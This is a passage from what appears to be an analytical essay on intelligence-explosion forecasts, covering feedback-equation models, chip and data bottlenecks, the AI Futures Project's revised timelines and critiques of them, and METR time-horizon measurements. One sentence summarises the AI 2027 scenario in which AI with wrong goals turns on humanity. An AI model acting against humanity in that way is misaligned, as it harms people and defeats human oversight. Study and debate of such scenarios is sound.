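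The uncertainty about r has a surprising effect on the dates. Li and colleagues took a range of values for r that matches the first of the three intervals and worked out how long the explosion would take for each. In 74% of cases r is above 1. Among those, the median wait is 17 months, but 15% of the waits are longer than five years and 7% are longer than ten. Applying the same range to an AI that takes over research at the start of 2030 gives roughly these probabilities:

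| When the formula reaches infinity | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 63% |
| 2035 to 2045 | 7% |
| After 2045 | 4% |
| Never | 26% |

Li and colleagues chose the range as an illustration. The table leaves out every obstacle except diminishing returns, so it is not a forecast. But the general pattern should hold under many changes to the numbers. The loop usually runs away within a few years or not at all, because a delay of decades requires r to be only just above 1. An average date of, say, 2040 would be misleading, since hardly any of the possible outcomes fall near it.

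### Shortages of chips, data and human time

Chips are the most serious of the other obstacles. Chan and colleagues estimate how large an AI workforce a company could run by dividing the amount of text its models can produce in a day by the amount they produce when doing a researcher's daily work. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task lasting up to eight hours. These figures give the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for errors. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need about as much computing power to run as current models do.

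These researchers would also need chips for their experiments. A company with a few thousand people might be able to run 20 million AI researchers but not have enough chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this problem in 2025. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data suggest software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

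More efficient software doesn't solve this problem by itself. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1% as much computing as the company's largest model. If researchers make training twice as efficient, an experiment of a given size needs half as much computing. But the company also trains a model that is effectively twice as large, so useful experiments have to be twice as large too. The company can therefore run only as many experiments as before, even with a thousand times as many AI researchers.

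However, experiments may not have to grow in this way. Researchers already use very small models to predict how large ones will perform, and better AI might predict more accurately or choose its experiments more carefully. Some improvements need few experiments or none. But an idea that works only at large scale, as the transformer largely does, might fail in a small test. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, which seems right. Companies keep private most of the information that would settle the question, such as how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI researchers.

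A shortage of data could also slow the loop. Text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to give useful examples to an AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, AI can make its own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. This is also partly true of AI research, where a program can test a change and measure the result. In biology, AI may have to wait for cells to grow. AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research well before it becomes superhuman at everything else.

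The third obstacle is work that AI can't yet do. If AI did nine-tenths of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research overall would go only ten times as fast. Davidson and three economists showed in 2026, using a model, that an explosion is possible in principle despite such tasks if AI takes over research on both software and hardware quickly enough. But nobody has good data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would slow progress.

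Some research also has to happen in order, because one result determines the next question. In an article cited by *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argues that limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research. Economists have tested the feedback equation on technologies that grew a few percent a year, but they have no comparable evidence about a workforce that multiplies a hundredfold in months.

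Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI that can replace human researchers will compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. The obstacles above don't rule this out, but each is a reason the explosion might not happen even if r is estimated to be above 1.

Companies could also deliberately weaken the loop by assigning AI researchers to safety or other work. Li and colleagues find that diverting a constant share of researchers only delays the singularity. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, diverting half of them lengthens the wait from 17 months to about 44. To prevent the singularity in this model, a company would have to keep increasing the share, to 47% when its AI was ten times as capable as at the start and 85% when it was a thousand times as capable. A competitor that diverted nobody would overtake it long before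 then.

### Walsh's argument about diminishing returns

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh doubted that self-improving AI would lead to runaway growth in intelligence. He observed that AI researchers tend to make easy gains at first and then find further progress very difficult. A machine could improve itself infinitely many times without becoming much more intelligent. For example, if the first improvement added half of its original intelligence, and each later one was half as large as the one before, the machine would never reach twice its original intelligence.

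The improvements to Walsh's machine shrink so fast that their sum has a ceiling, which is a stronger claim than that progress gets harder. The feedback equation already accounts for harder progress through β, and it still gives an explosion if extra researchers help enough. Research in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has needed more and more people to keep up the same pace, but this shows only that β is above zero.

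The total of ever-smaller improvements doesn't always have a ceiling. If they add ½, then ⅓, then ¼ and so on, the total eventually passes any number. Whether Walsh is right therefore depends on how quickly the improvements shrink. Past data can't show that, because a curve with a distant ceiling looks much like a curve without one. Ord similarly argues that the models' equation has no ceiling because economists chose a simple formula, and that other reasonable formulas have one.

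Walsh also argued that speed is not intelligence. A dog that thought a thousand times faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This objection applies directly to Solomonoff's model and the hardware forecasts, but less to a model that begins when AI can already do everything a human researcher does, because millions of such AIs could presumably work on making AI more intelligent as well as cheaper to run. Ord calls the result of the equation a "labour explosion" for this reason, and considers it something of a lower bound. He adds that nobody has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. But if AI can do only routine research, Walsh's comparison is fair. Clark also doubts whether AI can have original ideas.

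### The time each cycle takes

In the feedback equation, improvement is continuous, but in practice it comes in steps. A person or an AI has to design, train and deploy each new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite.

If every cycle takes at least a month, at most 60 fit into five years. Each cycle improves AI by a finite amount, so its capability is still finite at the end, however large the improvements are. For the formula to reach infinity, the cycle times must shrink towards zero fast enough that their total stays finite. Halving the time with each cycle is enough, as in Solomonoff's model. Cycles of 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on (12 divided by the cycle's number) also shrink towards zero, but their total time grows without limit, so the formula never reaches infinity.

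The length of each generation of AI improvement depends on what is being improved. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that make chips can take decades. Ord thinks the fastest loops would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Eth and Davidson have described an AI that shortens each generation by making its own training faster, but Ord expects training time to reach a minimum.

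According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can now take three months or more. Companies can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model after its main training, as Davidson and others have proposed, or by training more efficiently. It is unclear how much time these methods could save.

The calculated dates of 2034 and 2048 can't be when growth literally becomes infinite, but growth could still be faster than exponential. When Li and colleagues added a fixed three-month delay to the equation, using Chan and colleagues' exponents, the singularity disappeared. The total number of doublings AI had gone through still doubled about every six months.

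Ord finds another outcome plausible. At first, AI improves exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, the cycles get shorter and growth speeds up. Once they can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, AI approaches some limit and levels off. If this is right, no date stands out after the cycles stop getting shorter, so a forecaster has to choose a threshold, as Kurzweil did.

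The threshold would then matter less than it does for Kurzweil, because growth would be so much faster. Ord points out that AI could be dangerous even if it only sped up research by a constant factor of ten. If that speed-up began in 2030, the progress people would otherwise have made by 2045 would be complete by mid-2031. For a date in the early 2030s to be right, a large speed-up would therefore only have to last a year or two, and growth wouldn't have to become infinite or even keep accelerating.

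### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how strong the loop is now. It breaks the loop into links and measures each by its elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop. In an invented example, if making AI 1% better adds 0.5% to research effort, and 1% more effort makes AI 0.8% better, the product is 0.4. An improvement of 1% then leads to another of 0.4%, then 0.16%, and the total never exceeds about 1.7%. AI speeds up its own development in this example, but the effect dies away. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the last.

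Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself, although they seem to be getting stronger. This is compatible with estimates of r above 1, which describe what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. While people still do much of the work, better AI speeds up research less. Chan and colleagues agree that the loop is still below the threshold, but think the newest systems are probably approaching it.

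Two members of Cunningham's group, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, complain that people define "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways, which has caused a lot of confusion. A loop with a strength of 0.4 is recursive self-improvement in a loose sense, which is enough for Altman's "larval version", but only a loop above the threshold could produce the explosion to which the worked dates refer.

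Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI could become very good at tests of AI research without getting much better at other valuable work. Ord gives the extreme case of an AI that gets every task in some set right. Its average time between mistakes on those tasks would go to infinity, but it might still be unable to learn from experience or do anything outside the set. An accurately measured curve that goes to infinity is therefore not always evidence of a singularity.

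Rising growth rates also don't show that a curve is hyperbolic. Ord imagines an AI that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential, but the AI's capability would still be finite at every date. Measuring part of a curve can't show whether it will reach infinity by a finite date, because that depends on later growth.

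Telling accelerating progress from steady progress takes time, even when those are the only two possibilities. Li and colleagues calculated how long an observer with ideal information would have to watch to be right 95% of the time. This observer sees every improvement, knows the initial rate of improvement, and knows how much that rate would increase if the explosion were real.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements observed | Average months before the observer can tell | Average months left until infinity |
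|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The warning comes with most of the time still left if progress consists of many small improvements, but almost at the end if it consists of a few breakthroughs. Breakthroughs also make the date less certain. With improvements of 1%, 90% of the simulated explosions finish 15.5 to 17.9 months after they begin, but with tenfold improvements the range is 7 to 57 months.

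A real observer would do worse, because outsiders see published papers and new models but not the improvements that companies use internally, and nobody knows the starting pace exactly. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that an observer who did not know the starting pace would need about 60% more improvements to reach the same confidence.

They also ask when people would have to act. Suppose governments need twelve months to prepare a response and want a 95% chance of finishing before the formula reaches infinity. If each improvement is a doubling, they have to begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. Chan and colleagues' calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so on those numbers governments would have to begin before AI took over the research.

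## The AI Futures model and its date of 2034

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who had written about superhuman AI arriving in 2027, now expected superintelligence in 2034. The project is a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and its model is the most detailed published calculation that gives a date near 2035. The 2034 date seems to have come from a single run of the model, with every parameter set to the middle estimate of Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland. It was not the median of the model's simulations, or either man's own forecast.

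### AI 2027

The group became widely known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which an AI company automates its programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes the rest of the story, an arms race leads the United States and China to cut corners on safety, machines run most of the economy by about 2029, and AI with the wrong goals could turn on humanity as early as 2030. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the group wanted a concrete scenario they believed was realistic, and thought it strange that nobody had written one.

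Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year for these events. His median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing, and Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. Astral Codex Ten suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning events would move more slowly in about four out of five possible futures.

Two models accompanied the story, and both forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI as productive as a company's whole programming staff would be if every programmer were as good as the best one, worked thirty times as fast and had thirty copies. The first model used AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It started from 15 minutes at 80% success and extended the trend to a threshold that would indicate a superhuman coder. Lifland set the threshold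 at ten years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. The second model estimated when AI would match the best people on a set of AI research tasks, then added guesses of how long it would take to acquire several harder abilities. The models' median forecasts were 2027 and 2028.

Kokotajlo later explained that the group first set the story in 2027 because that was his own median, based on general arguments and a crude early version of the second model. The group therefore used the finished models more to check the date than to choose it.

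### Titotal's criticism of the 2027 models

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code and found the check unconvincing. The main complaint was about the shape of the time-horizon curve. Lifland and Jurkovic each put about 40% probability on a curve in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore becomes infinite around the start of 2029, whatever the starting horizon or threshold. When another reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

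The table shows how much the shape matters, before any speed-up from AI that helps with research. It assumes 2,000 working hours a year.

| Threshold | Doublings needed from 15 minutes | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month and a half | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed enormously about the threshold, but on the shrinking curve their disagreement makes a difference of only about eight months.

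One argument for this shape was that superhuman AI should manage tasks of any length, so its time horizon must eventually be infinite. Titotal replied that an AI able to do a task that would take a person a thousand years would already be extraordinarily powerful, so there was no need for an infinity. METR had also measured only 11 AI systems, and very different curves fit so few points. Titotal drew six, each of which is defensible if one accepts a story about which points to trust:

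| Curve | Reaches a month and a half | Reaches ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* curve with Jurkovic's estimates | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the faster pace of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration with no infinity | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the average pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | Never | Never |

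The two fastest curves have failed by Jurkovic's threshold, since no superhuman coder appeared in mid-2026. The other four remain possible. Titotal endorsed none of the curves, but five of the six reach both thresholds within about ten years, so the critique gives no strong reason to expect a much later date.

There were also plain mistakes. Titotal ran the formula for AI's effect on research backwards and found it implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was 3% to 30%. In the second model, a curve fitted to scores on the research tasks had no influence on the result, because the forecasters entered the date themselves. Titotal first called the write-up false on this point, but withdrew the word after finding the entered dates in one of its tables. A graph that Kokotajlo and others had shared as the forecast came from neither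 model.

The group accepted much of this. They apologised for the graph, dropped one of their arguments for the shrinking curve, and agreed that the research tasks perhaps did not belong in the second model. They defended guessing the highest possible score on those tasks because the alternative was no fit at all. Lifland also replaced the fixed 10% with a range and made other changes. These changes made his modelled dates about two years later.

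Gary Marcus has a more basic objection to forecasts of this kind. He argued in 2022 that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, was hitting a wall. If he is right, its progress won't continue as far as superintelligence. Kokotajlo replies that deep learning has broken through every wall it has hit so far. But he takes two limitations seriously, which are that AI struggles to learn continually from experience and that it needs huge amounts of data. He thinks people might solve both within a few years, and that AI might automate most AI research even if they don't. Past successes make this plausible, but they can't show that the next limitation will be as easy to overcome.

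### The model of December 2025

*AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) replaced both earlier models with one that runs from present-day AI to superintelligence. It measures capability by effective compute, the computing power a company would need to train an equally good AI with present-day methods. This equals the computing power the company uses for training, multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If computing power rises tenfold and software efficiency fivefold, effective compute rises fiftyfold.

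Software of efficiency S improves at the rate

g = T × X × S^(−β)

where T is research taste, X is the pace of experiments, and β measures how much harder progress becomes. This is the feedback equation that Chan and colleagues use, with taste and experiments in place of labour. The pace of experiments depends on computing power and programmers:

X = (α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is the computing power available for experiments, raised to the power 0.65, so ten times as much counts as only 4.5 times as much. L is the amount of programming labour, raised to the power 0.5, so a hundred times as many programmers count as ten times as many. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets their relative importance. The middle estimate of ρ is −0.155. Because ρ is negative, a limited supply of computing power puts an upper limit on X, however many programmers there are.

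**Automating coding.** The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones. To estimate when this will happen, the group extends METR's trend in time horizons to a length they judge sufficient. They then adjust for slower growth in chips, investment and staff, for AI that already helps with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. In the model, the share of programming tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve as effective compute rises. Tasks that only people can do delay the others, so the benefit stays fairly modest until AI can do nearly all programming tasks.

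**Automating research taste.** The second stage ends when AI matches the taste of the company's best researcher. In the model, the best researchers get 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. AI takes over from researchers whose taste is worse than its own. At first these are only the weakest, so the company's average taste hardly changes. Later everyone relies on the AI's judgement, and the average improves as fast as the AI does.

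**The intelligence explosion.** At this stage, AI does all the research, and more programmers add little because chips are scarce. Whether progress accelerates depends mainly on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose each doubling of effective compute brings *m* doublings of taste. With a fixed number of chips and no further gains in coding, g is proportional to S^(m − β), so progress accelerates if *m* is greater than β. The group calls this acceleration a taste-only singularity.

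Lifland's middle estimates make *m* 0.79 times β, so each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the one before. In the *AI 2027* version, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 45 months with the new estimate and 17 with the old one. Doublings come faster in the full model because it also adds chips.

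The last milestone is superintelligence, which the model places twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. For research taste, this means an AI that gets 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 51, times as much from each experiment as a median researcher. Nobody knows whether research taste that good is possible, though the model does include an upper limit on taste. A survey with twelve responses gives some support to the formula within the human range, but none beyond it.

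Kokotajlo and colleagues state openly that many of the numbers are "intuitive guesses".

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Growth of time horizons so far | METR's measurements |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | Speed at which AI passed through the human range on other tasks |
| Future growth in a company's chips and staff | Projection from present trends, with a slowdown |
| Time horizon that indicates an automated coder | Judgement |
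| Whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier | Mostly theoretical argument |
| Speed-up of research from unlimited programmers | Judgement, with a 90% range of 2 to 201 times |

The simulations draw these values at random from ranges that each forecaster sets. With Lifland's ranges, 38% of the runs include a taste-only singularity. Superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year in 26% of the runs and within three years in 43%, and the median wait is about five years. In some runs the explosion stalls until the company gets more chips.

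With every parameter set to its middle value, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the comparable version from April. About two of those years come from a smaller estimated benefit from early AI. The old model overstated this benefit because it assumed that software progress never gets harder and because it had a bug. Slower growth in chips and staff, a limit on computing power for experiments, and revised estimates of other parameters each added about a year. The group writes that fixing the model changed their views more than anything they had learned about AI in those months.

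### The source of the 2034 date

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complain that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view. At the time, the website showed a run that used Lifland's middle estimates.

Such a run is different from the median of many simulations, and here the gap is large. Lifland's own median for AGI was January 2035, which he wrote was a year and a half earlier than the model's, so the model's was in mid-2036. By AGI he means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence can't come before that, so its median date can't be earlier than mid-2036 in the simulations or January 2035 in Lifland's own forecast.

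| Forecast at the turn of 2026 | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, median | Mid-2032 | About 2029 |
| AGI, median | January 2035 | December 2030 |
| Superintelligence, median | January 2035 or later | December 2030 or later |
| Median wait from automated coder to superintelligence | About 2 years | About 1.5 years |
| Early possibilities | 10% for an automated coder by mid-2027 | 9% for dramatic change by the end of 2026 |
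| Late possibilities | 10% for no automated coder by 2085 | 6% for no AGI by 2050 |

Adding Lifland's two-year wait to mid-2032 doesn't give a reliable median of 2034, because medians don't add up in this way, particularly when the possible dates extend so late. His median for AGI is already later than that sum.

His personal forecast puts the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model does, to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of data. He made the later stages faster because the model leaves out AI that designs and manufactures chips or automates the wider economy. Kokotajlo felt that an automated coder was no more than five years away, but gave more weight to the model than to this intuition.

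The newspapers also compared Kokotajlo's most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with the result of a single run of the new model, which makes it look as if he had postponed superintelligence by seven years. His median for AGI had moved only from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, a member of the group, apparently Kokotajlo, described his shift for the automated coder as "more like from 2027 to 2029".

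Two other calculations give 2034, but for different events. GATE is a model from the research group Epoch AI, and its middle estimates put AGI in that year. Kokotajlo got 2034 for the automated coder when he assumed that time horizons grow only exponentially.

### Moving superintelligence to the 2040s

That last calculation changes only the parameter that makes each doubling of the time horizon easier than the last. Removing it while keeping Kokotajlo's other estimates moves the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. A reader who removed it on the website got 2042, apparently with Lifland's estimates. Superintelligence would then arrive in about 2044 if it follows the automated coder by the two years Lifland expects, or about 2047 if it follows by the model's five. This one plausible change therefore moves the model's date from the 2030s to around Kurzweil's 2045.

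Kokotajlo prefers the accelerating curve for the reason titotal rejected. If a time horizon means the length of task beyond which it is better to hire a person, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. This is a good argument that the curve must steepen or jump at some point, but not that it will do so before 2030. Kokotajlo acknowledges that someone who insists on an exponential curve might interpret time horizons differently, but they would then also need a different threshold for the automated coder.

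If time horizons keep doubling about every four months, as they seemed to be doing in 2025, Kokotajlo would expect an automated coder in 2030 even if growth stays exponential. He suspected that companies had caused this faster pace by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which AI learns from rewards for successful attempts. If so, the trend should return to its slower average, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at that rate once it took up most of their training budget. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that the acceleration was instead the beginning of the steep part of the curve.

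### The revisions of 2026

In December Kokotajlo had written that he had private information pointing towards an earlier date, and that he expected to move his forecast earlier within a few months. He did so in April 2026, when the AI Futures Project published an update that put his median for the automated coder at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030.

The method changed more in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) named two "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and people disagree about the shape of the curve. Titotal had made similar complaints a year earlier. The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

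In the simplest version, the gain (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that engineers already work twice as fast, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028. Other values give these dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift of an automated coder | Date |
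|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | May 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | March 2030 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

The 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound and comes from a METR study that probably underestimates the effect. The first figure means that AI speeds up engineers by 300% and the second by 4%, yet the dates in the table differ by only three years. Most of these dates depend on the gain growing at a constant fast pace, and nobody has a long enough series of good measurements to know whether it will.

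The other new method uses revenue. The leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The group extends this relationship to the revenue they would expect a company with an automated coder to have. In December they tried a cruder version, in which AI companies' revenue kept growing 4.1-fold a year, from about $20 billion to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031.

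Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than he gives it, because the same person chose the uncertain numbers for all three methods, and all three rely on the same model for future growth in chips and software. The group acknowledges that their existing views may have subconsciously biased their choices, although they tried not to look at the results while making them.

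The August version also slows the later stages, because it counts the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better software. But early results from a new test of research taste led Lifland to raise two estimates, which together increase *m* by about 16%. In December, *m* would have needed to be 27% higher for a taste-only singularity. Kokotajlo was already assuming that taste improves faster than Lifland now estimates.

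Lifland and colleagues said in August that their overall forecasts were slightly earlier than before. They charted their distributions for superintelligence but did not state the medians in the text. If Kokotajlo still expects about a year and a half between the automated coder and superintelligence, and Lifland about two years, their median dates for superintelligence are now roughly 2030 and 2032, or somewhat later because medians don't add exactly. Brendan Halstead, their co-author, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. With his estimates as inputs, the model gives 70% and nearly 90%, which he considers overconfident.

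All these forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The group had not made this clear before, and some members had assumed it even though the group's documentation implied the opposite. Without this assumption, the median dates would be later, because a law, a treaty or a company's decision to pause could delay progress. The group wants a delay and has published proposals for slowing AI down.

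*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project that returns to 2027. On 24 November, the project's own list of posts did not include this update, and its latest post on timelines was still the August update. The citation is therefore not good evidence that the group has changed its dates again.

### The record of changing dates

Lifland and colleagues have published their past AGI medians, which makes it possible to see how stable their judgement has been.

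| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Charles Platt's complaint that forecast dates keep receding fits Kokotajlo's forecasts between December 2022, when his median was about four and a half years away, and January 2026, when it was about five years away. The complaint doesn't fit Lifland's median, which went from 39 years away to nine between 2021 and 2026, or the April 2026 update, in which both men moved their dates for the automated coder earlier. Their forecasts have also become much more similar, but this is not independent confirmation, because they work together and use the same model.

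In December 2025, Kokotajlo left his median unchanged even though he expected to move it earlier. Forecasters who can predict the direction of a change should make it immediately. Kokotajlo may have wanted to check his private information first, but a reader who took the December median at face value got a later date than he expected.

The size of the changes is more informative than their direction. Correcting the treatment of early AI research moved the model's date by two years, and the choice between two reasonable curves moves it by five to eleven years. The three-year difference between medians of 2031 and 2034 is smaller than the effect of that choice, so it is weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. Lifland's range for the automated coder, with a 10% chance before mid-2027 and a 10% chance after 2085, better reflects how uncertain the model's forecasts are. The model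 does have the advantage that other people can check it for errors, which they can't do with Son's or Altman's personal judgement.

The group also tests its forecasts by grading *AI 2027* against events. By August 2026 it estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in the story. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Some predictions failed, including one that China would merge its leading AI projects by mid-2026, and the public paid less attention to AI than the story had predicted. Grading these predictions is a better test than fitting a curve, because the group wrote them down in advance. However, the group grades them itself and has dropped some of the older ones from the calculation. As of August 2026, the test also covered only the part of the story in which people still do most of the research. It could not confirm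 or refute what happens after AI takes over the research, which the story's superintelligence depends on.

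## What measurements of current AI systems show

People who expect a singularity by the mid-2030s often point to the length of the tasks current AI can complete, its combined score on many tests, its share of the research inside AI companies and, most recently, its results in mathematics. All of these rose quickly in 2026, which is strong evidence of rapid progress but weaker evidence that AI has started to drive its own progress.

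### Time horizons

The best-known measurement is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a large set, mostly from software engineering. It then gives the tasks to an AI and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The AI's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, although it may finish them in minutes.

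The table's values up to 2025 come from METR (2026), which re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
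| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

The horizon's doubling time depends on the starting year and the tasks used. METR's January figures give 196 days from 2019 onwards, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. On the older set of tasks, the doubling time from 2024 was 109 days. Switching to the new tasks raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper although the models had not changed.

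The 89-day figure may be too fast for another reason. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI crossed most of the easy stretch in 2024, when the leading horizon rose from about 6 minutes to 40. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, both past that stretch, the horizon doubled about every 113 days, which is close to the four months that many forecasters now use.

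Values above 16 hours are unreliable because METR had too few tasks that the newest models could not do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because a test can't show how much harder a task an AI could have managed if it solves most of the hardest ones. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

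In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but AI remains weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at programming. None of the AI-designed tests that METR's staff scored was useful to them. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

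Harder tasks won't remove every problem. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unlike real work. A computer scores them, they require no cooperation, and mistakes usually have minor consequences. If the people METR timed were ten times slower than specialists in the relevant field, as some may have been, the true horizons would be a tenth as long. The growth rate would stay the same, provided the error was equal for short and long tasks. AI would then reach any given horizon about 13 months later if horizons double every four months, or 23 months later if they double every seven.

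### From 16 hours to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long as 16 hours, or about seven doublings. Counting from March 2026, AI would reach a horizon of a working year in July 2028 if each doubling takes four months (28 months in total), or in April 2030 if each takes seven (49 months).

These dates are for 50% success, and few employers would trust an AI with a year's work at those odds. The computer scientist and author Ramez Naam, one of the most detailed critics of these forecasts, writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was about four hours. Starting the projection from four hours adds two doublings.

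| Doubling time | One working year at 50% success | One working year at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 months | July 2028 | March 2029 |
| 7 months | April 2030 | June 2031 |

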